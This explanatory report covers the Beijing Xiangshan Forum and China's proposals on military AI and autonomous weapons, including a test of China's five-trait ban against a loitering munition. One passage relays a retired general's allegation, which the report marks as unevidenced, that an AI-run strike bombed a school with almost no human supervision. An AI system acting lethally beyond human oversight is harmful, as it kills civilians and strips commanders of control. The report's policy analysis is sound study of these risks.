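# The Beijing Xiangshan Forum and China's Positions on Military AI Governance

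## What is the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, and who runs it?

The Beijing Xiangshan Forum is China's main defence and security conference. Over three days each autumn, defence ministers, officers, diplomats and academics from about a hundred countries gather in Beijing for speeches, panels and private meetings. The lead host is the China Association for Military Science, a body tied to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

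Most of the programme concerns wars, regional disputes and relations between the major powers, and artificial intelligence is a smaller item. The forum still matters to anyone trying to work out what limits on military AI China would accept, because PLA officers and military scholars discuss the subject there with foreigners present. StratNews Global's *China To Launch Security Forum As Regional Tensions Rise* reported before the 2025 edition that delegates from Western and neighbouring countries come partly to learn about the PLA's weapons and its opaque leadership.

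### From a scholars' meeting to a ministers' stage

Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks. In Track 1, governments talk to each other and can make commitments. Track 2 is only for outside experts, such as academics, retired officers and think-tank staff, who can propose ideas without having to commit to them. Track 1.5 brings officials and outside experts into the same discussion.

The forum began as a Track 2 dialogue. The association held the first meeting on 23 October 2006, under the name International Forum of the China Association for Military Science, and repeated it every two years until it became annual with the fifth edition in 2014. A think tank, the China Institute for International Strategic Studies, joined as second organiser in 2015, and the organisers added "Beijing" to the name in 2018. Despite the annual schedule, the forum met only four times from 2015 to 2019, and then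 came a long break. Singapore's defence minister told the tenth edition, in 2023, that participants had last met in 2019 (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2023). The thirteenth edition, from 15 to 17 September 2026, marked the forum's twentieth anniversary.

The forum is better described as a Track 1.5, or semi-official, event than as a Track 1, or intergovernmental, conference, as some reference works call it. Ministers attend, but they share the programme with professors and news commentators, and the panels involve no negotiation. The Chinese military and the state news agency also use the Track 1.5 label. China Military Online's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum All Set on Schedule* (2026) describes how a Track 2 exchange among scholars, with just over ten countries, grew into a Track 1.5 event with more than a hundred. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) likewise refers to semi-official talks. Track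 1 business in the strict sense takes place on the sidelines. Sputnik's *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026) reports that the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, held separate talks that year with his counterparts from Myanmar, Belarus, Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia.

### How an edition works

An association and a think-tank formally run the forum, but the military is visible at every step. A Defence Ministry spokesman announced the 2026 dates and issued the general invitation to defence leaders and scholars, according to Xinhua's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum to be held in mid-September* (2026). Twelve days later a serving officer, Senior Colonel Li Fei of the China Association for Military Science, presented the agenda to the press, according to Xinhua's *Upcoming Xiangshan Forum in Beijing to focus on advancing stability, security* (2026). China's defence minister, Dong, invites his foreign counterparts.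 Singapore's defence minister began his 2025 address by saying he had come at Dong's invitation, and then congratulated the two hosts, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Speech by Minister for Defence at 12th Xiangshan Forum Second Plenary* (2025). It is less clear who drafts the panels and vets the speakers.

Control of the guest list lets the host influence which views are heard at the forum. In September 2026, when relations between Beijing and Tokyo were at a low, Sing Tao Daily's *香山論壇開幕多國派員出席* (2026) linked to a story whose headline reported that Japanese officials had not been invited. Yukio Hatoyama, a former Japanese prime minister, did attend, and he agreed with the host. *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Feng and Shen, 2026), a story in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that he told one session the current Japanese prime minister's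 remarks on Taiwan were "extremely regrettable".

The 2026 programme had several layers:

- **Expert discussions and interviews** filled the first day, before the formal opening. About 200 experts and scholars took part. In one of the staged interviews a former Chinese ambassador to Washington and an American specialist on the PLA discussed relations between their countries. A session on AI safety governance also took place that day.
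- **Four plenary sessions** gave ministers and heads of international organisations the main stage. The subjects were international order and strategic stability, local conflicts, Asia-Pacific security and the role of developing countries. Dong's keynote speech came first.
- **Eight parallel sessions** took up narrower questions, such as sea-lane security and relations between major powers.
- **Closed-door seminars** dealt with subjects on which participants would be guarded in public, including the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. A British participant told Xinhua that Ukrainians and Russians had sat at the same table in one of the 2025 seminars.

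The organisers also hold a smaller Navigator Meeting in spring, which previews the forum's themes. In May 2026 it drew over 120 officials, experts and journalists from more than 40 countries and international organisations, according to China Daily's *2026 Beijing Xiangshan Forum Navigator Meeting opens in Beijing* (2026). Its agenda included international order and Asia-Pacific security, which became plenary topics in September. Participants were also due to discuss how to control the risks of using emerging technologies in war.

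The forum does not produce a binding text. Reporting on the editions from 2023 to 2026 describes speeches, panels and bilateral meetings, but no treaty or negotiated declaration. Before the 2024 edition, analysts told Choi and Wang, in *China's top security conference about 'clarifying positions'*, that they expected governments to clarify their positions but not resolve their disputes. What Chinese officials say about AI at the forum does not commit China to anything, but it is evidence of what China wants others to hear, and sometimes of what it thinks.

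### Who comes, and at what rank

Attendance has grown, although the published figures cover different groups. China said that representatives of 90 countries were taking part in October 2023 (Ehret, 2023). *China kicks off top security forum amid global tensions* (Li, 2024) reported over 500 representatives from more than 90 countries in 2024. StratNews Global, relying on Xinhua, reported 1,800 people from 100 countries in 2025. The figure probably more than tripled in one year because the counting method changed, and the 2024 figure may cover only official delegates. In 2026 the organisers spoke of around 2,000 guests from more than 100 countries, regions and international organisations, including scholars and observers (Feng and Li, 2026, *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security*). The Defence Ministry gave a lower count of almost 100 official delegations,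 with more than 60 people of ministerial or military-chief rank or above (Xinhua, 2026, *Nearly 100 countries, regions, international organizations to attend upcoming Xiangshan Forum*).

The rank of the American delegation rises and falls with relations between the two militaries. In 2023, when high-level military contact had lapsed, the Pentagon sent Cynthia Carras, its China country director, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. In 2024, after talks had resumed, it sent the more senior Michael Chase, deputy assistant secretary of defense for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, according to the U.S. Department of War. In 2025 it sent only the defence attaché from its Beijing embassy, which a spokesperson called "the appropriate level of representation". Carras returned in 2026 as principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, the title given in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual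 Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Some observers took her return as a sign of warmer ties. Global Times' editorial *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026) was more cautious, correctly noting that her rank did not break with established practice. She outranked the 2025 attaché but not the 2024 delegation head.

Many other Western governments stayed away in 2023 or sent small, junior teams, and diplomats described most Western and allied delegations in 2025 as relatively low-level. South Korea, a US ally, sent an official from its defence university that year. China's neighbours in Southeast Asia have sent more senior officials. The defence ministers of Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore and Cambodia took part in the 2026 plenaries, while Malaysia, whose minister had come in 2025, sent a deputy, according to Advance.hr's *Kina otvara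 svoj sigurnosni forum* (2026). France and Russia sent senior officials.

### A rival to Singapore, and a stage for China's security programme

Western governments that send junior people to Beijing tend to prefer the Shangri-La Dialogue, the yearly defence conference in Singapore. China has billed the forum as its answer to that event. Critics object to how much the host controls. *China defence minister urges nations to curb regressive historical trends* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, calls the forum "tightly scripted" and the Singapore meeting "more freewheeling". Two years earlier, Chen's *Beijing kicks off annual defence forum amid multiple regional disputes*, also for Reuters, called it "highly choreographed". China, for its part, sent military experts and scholars to Singapore in May 2026 in place of its defence minister for the second year running, according to Hürriyet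 Daily News' *Pentagon chief says US seeks stable equilibrium with China in Asia* (2026).

Critics also see the forum as a platform for attacking the United States, and the speeches support this view more in some years than in others. In 2023 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, accused the West of risking a direct clash between nuclear powers, and General Zhang Youxia, then one of China's most senior officers, criticised "some countries" without naming them. According to The Star's *China's defence minister urges greater unity to avoid 'law of the jungle'* (2025), Dong's opening speech in 2025 contained several veiled criticisms of Washington and seemed more hawkish than his speech the year before. In 2026, a week before Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States, Dong avoided criticising it directly, and his warnings about militarism seemed to be aimed at Japan. The tone changes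 with the diplomatic calendar, which is a reason not to read too much into one year's speech.

The programme that the speeches promote, the Global Security Initiative, changes less. Xi launched it in 2022, and it opposes military blocs and states that seek their own security at the expense of others. Chinese ministers can promote it without using its name. In 2025 Dong condemned Cold War thinking and warned against "coercing others to take sides", and Sim and Zhao reported in *China's defence minister warns against Western 'bullying', rallies regional allies* that he also criticised military alliances. In 2026 he said that security should be "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable", the initiative's opening formula, and contrasted this with an outdated zero-sum mentality. He told developing countries that development was their greatest guarantee of security. The same speech included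 a proposal for security talks on AI, outer space and the deep sea, so his audience heard it as part of a larger argument about how the world should be ordered and whose alliances stand in the way.

The forum's defenders answer that it lets states speak that are seldom heard. Wu Shicun, who heads a Chinese maritime research centre, told Feng and Shen that "even the defense minister of a small developing country" can speak there. Feng and Li report that Russian and Ukrainian representatives shared a stage in 2026, and that Iranians and Americans sat in on the same discussion. At a warm-up event in 2023, a Chinese defence expert said the arrival of delegations from both Armenia and Azerbaijan was a sign that developing countries look to China for help with regional security, according to SCMP's *Why Beijing Xiangshan Forum is where the Global South can find security*.

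Most of this testimony comes from Chinese experts and state media, or from guests who accepted the invitation. Singapore offers a better test. The Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Dr Ng* reports that Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, told his hosts at the first plenary of 2024 that China would need inclusivity and universality to keep the support of most countries. He was polite, but he was advising a great power in its own capital, and nobody could have scripted the advice for him. So smaller states do get a hearing. It is unclear whether they have any influence over China's positions, and they have little to show for the hearing because the conference ends without an agreed text.

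### Autonomous weapons and intelligentized warfare

Two terms come up constantly when people at the forum talk about AI. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. United Nations papers use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". A drone that searches an area by itself and strikes whatever matches a stored description is an autonomous weapon even if its software is crude, while even an advanced drone is not one if a pilot watches a screen and decides when to fire.

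Intelligentized warfare, a much broader term, is the PLA's own name for war in which AI and autonomous systems shape command, sensing and combat. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes it as the successor to "informatized" warfare, in which networks carry information to commanders and weapons. In intelligentized warfare, AI also does some of the interpreting and deciding. Chinese military writers expect it to speed up the cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts, so that the faster side can act before the slower one has understood the situation. Some of them also warn that shorter decision times and faulty machine assessments could make nuclear war more likely.

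The official goals give a clear direction but are vague about amounts. In his report to the 2022 Communist Party congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". One benchmark for 2027, the PLA's centenary, is to pursue informatization and intelligentization in parallel, whereas earlier thinking put one after the other. By 2035, the next milestone, the PLA wants to have modernised, with AI as a main pillar. Chinese analysts speak of "overtaking on the curve", meaning that a change of technology offers a chance to pass the United States. Yuan judges that China has not yet done so but is closing the gap quickly.

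China has already shown some of the hardware in public. At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA displayed large submersible drones for the first time, though analysts questioned whether the parade's new weapons were operational. Decode39's *Robo-Warfare with Chinese characteristics. Beijing unveils its military AI* describes an armed robot dog moving alongside soldiers during Steppe Partner 2026, an exercise with Mongolia. Yuan also describes military vehicles that can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously, and robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

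A parade shows what a government wants others to see, and an exercise shows that troops have at least begun to train with a machine. Neither shows whether the machine can choose a target and fire by itself. A robot dog with a rifle looks the same from the outside whether a soldier or software controls its targeting and firing.

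## What has been said about military AI at the forum?

At the 2019 forum, the last before a long break, there was already concern that military AI would make wars easier to start. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, told delegates that replacing soldiers with machines could prevent casualties and so make combat more acceptable, "but in the same way it also makes war easier". Lora Saalman, then at the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, shared the concern and thought a race for AI weapons could destabilise the global order, according to Huang (2019), in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*. Delegates also complained that AI was widening the gap between powerful states and everyone else.

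Yao argues that even a robot that works perfectly weakens governments' fear of casualties, which is one of the things that hold them back. Speakers at later editions worried more about machines that make mistakes or escape control, a problem that is perhaps easier for a military to admit to.

### 2023 and 2024: the Global AI Governance Initiative

When the forum resumed at the end of October 2023, Chinese speakers could cite a new official text, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced on 18 October at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing. Most of it concerns civilian AI. It calls for AI that puts people first and serves good ends, respect for national sovereignty, and an equal right for all countries, large or small, to develop and use the technology. It opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold other countries back, which is a complaint about American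 export controls, though the text does not name them. It also recommends testing AI systems according to their level of risk, protecting personal data, giving developing countries more of a voice, and discussing an international governing body within the United Nations.

The Initiative's only sentence on military AI states that all countries, especially major ones, should take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to researching, developing and using AI in the military field. This scope is wide and formally includes China, but the obligation is very light. The sentence does not define military AI, rule out any weapon, mention nuclear command or provide for inspections. Under another clause, developers should keep AI under human control at all times, but that clause concerns AI in general and does not specify when a person must approve a strike. A government could therefore endorse the whole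 Initiative and still field an autonomous weapon.

PLA writers describe the Initiative in grander terms. Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Science wrote a commentary, *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (2026), for the opening day of the 2026 forum in the PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper. Xie credits the Initiative with giving the world a systematic and practical guide to action. That may be a fair description of the civilian parts, but the one sentence on military AI only addresses attitude, which seems too little to guide an army.

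Xie also shows how China has built on the Initiative since 2023. He lists AI cooperation through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security grouping of China, Russia and other mostly Asian states) and through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. He also includes China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025. A year later, in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi asked how to ensure security "when algorithm is part of decision making" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists, treats the Shanghai meeting as Beijing's chance to pitch an alternative model for AI development, and mentions two further government initiatives. The additions Xie describes concern who writes the rules and who shares in the technology, and they give armed forces no new duties.

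Foreign participants had asked for more than this. Xie recalls that Gilles Carbonnier, vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called at an earlier forum for a binding international mechanism on AI and similar technologies to keep lethal autonomous weapons under effective human control. Lampros Stergioulas, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, warned that militarised AI could pose a global threat comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and wanted international agreements and transparent governance. Xie does not say whether they spoke in 2024 or another year.

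According to a PLA writer, participants reached a basic consensus that military AI must not descend into disorder and that technology must stay under human control and international rules. This is easier to agree with than what Carbonnier asked for. Nearly every government says it favours human control, but far fewer want a treaty that defines it.

### 2025: a seminar on technology and warfare

The 2025 edition opened two weeks after the Beijing parade at which the PLA showed its new drones. At an opening-day seminar on technological innovation and the evolution of warfare, You Guangrong, a research fellow at the Academy of Military Science, said that technology "should bring peace instead of war". According to Li Shangyi (2025), in *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance*, he also said that unmanned and AI-powered equipment was blurring the line between military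 and non-military uses, and he urged countries to stay open to technology and not to isolate themselves. He was right about the blurring, but China contributes to it through military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing on civilian industry and research for military ends, which Yuan lists among the supports for the PLA's work on AI.

The foreign guests whom Li quotes did not press him on this, and the state-run China Daily reported no disagreement in the room. Ahmed Saeed, who heads a maritime institute in Pakistan, said that innovation could not be stopped, only made safe, and that China's forces were "inherently non-aggressive". Stepan Grigoryan, who runs an Armenian think tank, praised China for growing stronger without fighting wars abroad.

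Civilian Chinese experts put more weight on inequality. Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that the gap in technical capability was reducing developing countries' influence over AI standards, and said that China wanted the United Nations to lead. His own institute, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2025), reports that he spoke that afternoon in an expert dialogue on AI development and governance. Participants also recommended open-source technology to keep the divide from widening, according to *Experts call for cooperation on tech upgrades* (Jiang Chenglong, 2025). Song Haitao, dean of an AI research institute in Shanghai, called the governance of military AI "a fundamental consensus" but did not say what the consensus was.

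Saalman, by then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, raised a more specific concern in a 2025 interview on the sidelines of the forum. She said that AI and cyberattacks were speeding up conflicts and leaving less time to communicate, and that some countries might adopt "proactive defense", according to China Daily's *Lora Saalman* (2025). The phrase usually means acting against an attacker before they strike. Faster conflict makes that more tempting and leaves less time to find out whether an attack is coming.

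### 2026: red lines, and how to check them

AI had a larger place on the 2026 programme. It came up in an open interview session, in a parallel session and in a closed-door seminar on AI and future war. Stergioulas, attending for the third time, said that discussion of AI safety had grown with each recent edition, according to CCTV News's *太空、AI、核安全* (2026).

The open session, "Strengthening International AI Safety Governance", took place on 15 September, the day before the formal opening. China Military Online's *汇聚多方智慧* (2026) lists it as one of six "high-end interviews". The moderator was Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel who heads an institute for defence technology and strategy at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. His guests were Vladimir Norov, a former secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and Obaid Al Ketbi, a former general and assistant foreign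 minister from the United Arab Emirates. Only Chinese state media seem to have reported what they said. The fullest account, by Feng and Shen, quotes the guests but not Zhu.

Norov supported China's plan for a world AI body, which he saw as a way for humans to oversee the technology. Al Ketbi wanted governments to draw clear red lines, above all for AI in military operations, and wanted multinational AI companies working in conflict areas to undergo security audits. He said the public should know who developed a system, who is using it and for what purpose. He wanted governments to set the limits, companies to take responsibility, and experts to handle verification.

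Other participants saw verification as the problem. David Santoro, president of the Pacific Forum, an American think tank, told Feng and Shen in a separate interview that AI arms control was not yet possible. He thought the best states could do for now was talk about how they saw the technology and how they used it.

The next day, Guo Xiaobing, who directs the arms control centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a government-linked think tank, explained why arms control is difficult in newer fields. Nuclear arms control has treaties, inspections and long practice to draw on. In the newer fields, Guo said, the technology changes quickly, much of it has both civilian and military uses, and many kinds of actors are involved. The rules therefore lag behind, and compliance is hard to check. Pei Yongzhen's *直面风险挑战 探寻解决之道* (2026), in the PLA Daily, reported his remarks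 from the parallel sessions.

To illustrate his point, suppose two states agree that their armed drones will fire only when a person approves. An inspector could find a working approval step in a drone, but after she left, a technician could load different software without changing the drone's appearance. To be confident that the agreement was being kept, she would need lasting access to code that no military wants to show a rival. Missiles are easier to verify because an inspector can count them in their silos, and building more takes time and leaves traces. Al Ketbi's three questions about developer, user and purpose are also easier to answer than what the software does, which may be a reason to start with them.

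*Harvard expert on behavioral arms control, China-US ties at Xiangshan Forum* (Xu, 2026) reports that Francesca Giovannini, who runs Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom, addressed the same problem and called for a rethink of traditional arms control. The "behavioral arms control" in the headline limits what states do rather than how many weapons they own. This suits software better, but compliance is still hard to prove because a violation may come to light only after it has happened.

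The parallel session on the risks of military uses of emerging technology, and how to control them, met on the afternoon of 16 September. Pei visited it and two others, on arms control and on space. His article appears to be the only published account of the session, but it mixes the three together, so it is often unclear who spoke in which one. Pei reports that Shang Shimin, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, said humanity is giving up control over technology without noticing.

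Pei does not report how Shang developed the point, but one version of it is familiar from other automated systems. A staff officer might start by checking every target that the software proposes. Because the software is nearly always right and there are more targets each week, the checks get shorter until the officer approves targets without really checking them, even though nobody decided to hand over the decision. A rule that only requires a human in the process would not prevent this, because the officer is still part of the process.

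The other speakers Pei names talked more about rules and fairness. Zhao Weibin, a researcher in the forum's own secretariat, said that space law had not advanced since the 1960s and 1970s and that cyberspace still lacked binding rules that all states accept. She saw too much "soft law", meaning voluntary principles, and no "hard law". Her criticism is fair and also applies to the Global AI Governance Initiative. Norov said that AI must not become an exclusive club for a few countries. Pei also reports that unnamed experts wanted weapons to stay under human control at all times.

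Towards the end of the article, he states China's official position, which opposes using an advantage in AI to seek absolute military hegemony. Here the newspaper is speaking for the state, so this statement should not count as a finding of the session.

Carlos Branco, a retired Portuguese major general who once directed cooperation and regional security on NATO's international military staff, was blunter than anyone in Pei's article. He told reporters that war had not yet fully tested AI. As an example, he said that American forces had bombed a school during the US-Israeli war against Iran, in an operation that AI carried out almost without human supervision, and that a human supervisor would probably have stopped it. The Paper's *北约退役少将* (2026) gives no evidence for the allegation, so it is best read as Branco's opinion.

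Chu (2026), in *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*, provides the main account by a foreign news agency. She reports for Reuters that a range of delegates feared unchecked AI development, and that panellists thought AI had dangerously shortened the time governments and militaries have to decide, while misinformation was destroying public trust before they could respond. She adds that China and the United States remained divided on how to control the technology in military systems, including nuclear weapons. Her report confirms, independently of the Chinese press, that the concern was real and fairly widespread.

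Dong Jun made the only 2026 statement on AI that carried a minister's authority. According to Sputnik, he warned of hidden risks in new fields, namely military abuse and dangers that spread across borders. He said states should prepare early, hold security talks on AI, outer space and the deep sea, assess risks together, share experience and make rules. He did not name a weapon to limit or a forum for the talks. CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) put AI in its headline. The Defence Ministry's short summary, reprinted in Science and Technology Daily's *第十三届北京香山论坛开幕* (2026), mentions "emerging fields" but not "artificial intelligence". A summary is limited evidence, but this suggests that AI was not the part of the speech the ministry most wanted to publicise.

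### How Chinese military scholars reason about risk

Remarks at the forum are short, and the reasoning behind them is easier to follow in published work. Yuan surveys this literature, which includes articles in the PLA Daily and defence journals as well as papers by civilian academics. These writers worry most about nuclear weapons, which the open sessions discussed only briefly.

They argue that AI shortens the time between detecting a threat and having to respond, so commanders depend more on the machine's assessment. That assessment can be wrong because the data were sparse or biased, or because an enemy tampered with the system. This line of work, which includes a 2022 article on strategic stability by Zhang Dongdong that Yuan cites, also holds that AI systems are "black boxes", so neither side can work out why the other's system recommended something or what it will recommend next. In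 a crisis, this would add to each government's uncertainty about its adversary. In the worst case, a government could launch a nuclear first strike that it would not have ordered with more time to think.

A second argument concerns the survival of China's nuclear forces. Deterrence requires that enough weapons survive an attack to strike back. Luo Yi warned in a 2019 article that AI could increase the risk of nuclear war, and writers who make this argument worry that autonomous systems will become good at finding and tracking an adversary's nuclear weapons. In 2025 Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao applied this concern to the United States. In their view, American surveillance with AI could locate Chinese launchers on land and at sea, precise conventional or nuclear weapons could then destroy them, and better missile defences could stop what remained. A government that fears losing its weapons has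 a reason to use them early, so AI can make a crisis more dangerous even when it works as intended. This is close to Yao's 2019 argument.

Jiang Tianjiao (2025), a civilian academic at Fudan, also appeared at the 2025 forum, where he talked to Xinhua about the role of BRICS in AI governance. His interview was about cooperation among emerging economies, while his published work is about a military balance that he thinks is turning against China.

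There is also a risk that countries confuse conventional and nuclear war, because some command and communication networks serve both kinds of forces. If one side attacks an AI-assisted network to win a conventional battle, the other may believe it is losing control of its nuclear weapons. According to Yuan's survey, the danger depends on how much control humans keep, whether the AI is a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence.

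The scholars do not conclude from this that the PLA should do without AI. In a 2022 PLA Daily article, Zhou Guohui and colleagues called for faster adoption of AI in command decisions. Yuan lists the benefits such writers expect: more efficient and accurate data handling, a better picture of the battlefield, better rehearsal through war games, and shorter decision times, which also appear among the dangers.

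The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Speed helps whichever side is faster, but it endangers both once each is rushing to keep up. An army that gave up AI on its own would lose the advantage and still face a hurried opponent. In 2020 a Defence Ministry spokesperson called intelligent military systems a major trend in global military development. Someone who believes this will expect intelligentized warfare whether or not China wants it, so it makes sense to prepare for it while asking for rules that apply to everyone.

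The argument is coherent, and strategists in any large military could make it, but it gives no one a reason to slow down first. Scholars can endorse it whether they want both great powers to slow down or only the United States, and it is seldom clear from the reported speeches which they want.

At the forum, Chinese experts usually present the gap in AI technology between countries as an injustice to developing countries, and Norov called it a security problem in its own right. A country without AI cannot easily defend itself against one that has it, and it has little say when others write the rules. But China is one of the two largest AI powers, and most of the states it speaks for are nearly as far behind China as they are behind the United States. Sharing civilian AI with them would narrow the civilian gap but do little about the military one, and no speaker is reported to have offered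 to share military AI or to hold it back.

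## What rules does China propose for military AI and autonomous weapons?

China has made its most detailed proposals in Geneva, not at the forum. It submits them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The treaty has five protocols, each on one kind of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol. A Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) handles talks on autonomous weapons.

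### The 2021 position paper

On 13 December 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI to the CCW's sixth review conference. According to Xinhua (2021), he called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention. The paper, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021), contains short demands under eight headings.

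China's firmest proposals concern human control. Weapon systems "must be under human control", and a human must bear final responsibility for what they do. States should train operators, hold people to account, and keep humans interacting with a weapon from development to use. New weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Governments should regulate military AI by tier and category, which presumably means stricter rules for riskier uses, and should not field technology prematurely if it could cause serious harm. The rule on stopping a weapon is weaker because it requires only "efforts" to ensure that humans can suspend it at any time, so a state that tried and failed would still have complied.

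China also says countries should not seek "absolute military advantage" ("absolute military superiority" in the South China Morning Post's quotation from Li's speech). It says they should never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, or use a lead in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty and territorial security. China also objects to "overstretching the notion of national security" and to man-made barriers in science and technology. This is probably the same complaint about American export controls that it made two years later in the Global AI Governance Initiative.

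It is unclear what the clause on absolute advantage would forbid, because China does not define "absolute" and any government can describe its own lead as relative. The clause on sovereignty also has a large gap, because China regards Taiwan as its own territory and would not accept that the clause covered a war over the island.

The paper does not define human control, mention nuclear weapons, or use the phrase "autonomous weapon". It bans nothing and requires no reporting or inspections that would let one state check on another. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the paper as "gibberish". The headline is right, but "gibberish" seems unfair, because the clauses on accountability and premature use are sensible. However, they include no test for telling when a state has broken them.

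### From a protocol to a definition

China had asked for more five years earlier, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), written for the previous review conference. It doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and said they could not make proportionate decisions, which weigh likely civilian harm against military gain. It also thought that responsibility for their use would be hard to assign. China did not think governments' legal reviews of their own new weapons were enough, because these reviews differ from country to country and have no binding force. It therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, "to fill the legal gap".

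China's model for a treaty was the CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. That protocol bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so a treaty built on it would also need to define precisely which weapons it covers. China wanted states to agree on definition and scope first. It rejected "meaningful human control", the phrase many treaty supporters prefer, as too vague.

The Chinese papers of 2021 and 2022 refer only to "human control", and China has never defined that phrase as strictly as it wanted others to define their own terms. Later commentators sometimes miss this. For example, Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has consistently insisted on meaningful human control.

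*China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) recounts how China changed its position twice within days in April 2018. A new position paper left out China's earlier support for a protocol and described autonomous weapons by five traits, so narrowly that few weapons would qualify. Then, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, so states could still develop, build and stockpile the weapons.

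On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania interpreted this as strategic ambiguity that let China keep its options open while sounding supportive of a ban. The two announcements do not strictly conflict, because a ban on use would not prohibit the contest, and a swarm that operators can call off would not fit the 2018 description.

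### The five traits, tested on one weapon

China sets out its proposal most fully in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the expert group. It would divide autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. China argues against a general ban on the grounds that autonomy in some steps of an attack need not cause indiscriminate harm, and that states have legitimate defence needs. For example, a reconnaissance drone can fly itself without raising humanitarian concerns.

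A loitering munition is a good test of where the line falls. This is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose the software picks targets by itself from stored descriptions of enemy vehicles, and an operator can recall the drone by radio.

| Trait of the unacceptable class | Meaning in the 2022 paper | Does this munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
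| Lethality | A payload sufficient to kill, and the means to use it | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control at any point in the task | Probably not, because the operator can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the operation once it has begun | No, because the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | The device kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target | No, because it searches for particular vehicles |
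| Evolution | The device learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities further than humans expected | No, because its software does not change after launch |

Only the first trait clearly applies. The second requires the absence of both human intervention and human control, and being able to recall a weapon is a form of control, although one could argue that an operator who never uses the radio has left the whole task to the machine.

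China proposes a legal prohibition on systems "with all of the five characteristics", so the text is fairly clear that a weapon must have all five to be banned. The list is introduced with the words "include but not limited to", but if a weapon must have every trait on the list, each addition narrows the ban. Mako also reads the traits as cumulative. The munition has one of them, or two at most, so it does not count as unacceptable.

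To be acceptable, a weapon must always be under human control, humans must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law, including proportionality. The munition's recall link meets the second condition and probably the first, as China uses the term "human control". The third is harder to meet if, as China wrote in 2016, autonomous weapons cannot make proportionate decisions. A person must then make those decisions in advance, for instance by sending the munition only where there are no civilians. China does not explain in the 2022 paper whether it still holds its 2016 view. Subject to that doubt, the munition falls in the acceptable class.

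If the enemy jams the radio and the munition carries on without it, nobody controls the munition or can stop it, so it has the first three traits. China's ban still does not cover it, because it looks for particular vehicles and does not learn. It does not meet the conditions for the acceptable class either, so it belongs to neither category, even though China presents the two as covering all autonomous weapons. This is a realistic case, because jamming is one of the main reasons to let a drone find its own targets.

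### Is the banned class nearly empty?

Critics object that the ban would prohibit almost nothing. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth trait, killing regardless of target, is enough to make most of the banned class unlawful without a new treaty. The third and fifth traits describe a machine that few commanders would want. Kania points out that the PLA has a highly centralised command culture and hesitates to give even its own people much freedom, so it would be unlikely to release a weapon it could not control. A treaty that bans only such machines could also do harm by implying that everything else is legitimate.

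The PLA's own definition of an AI weapon supports the critics. Kania quotes a 2011 military dictionary that defines it as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The loitering munition fits that definition, but the description Chinese diplomats chose excludes it.

The narrow ban still has some merit. The laser protocol is also narrow, and states agreed on it in a body where one objection is enough to stop a treaty. Each state now judges for itself whether its new weapons are lawful, and a named prohibition would take that decision away from national governments for the weapons it covers. Mako notes that China is obliged to carry out these legal reviews but, like other major powers, reveals very little about them.

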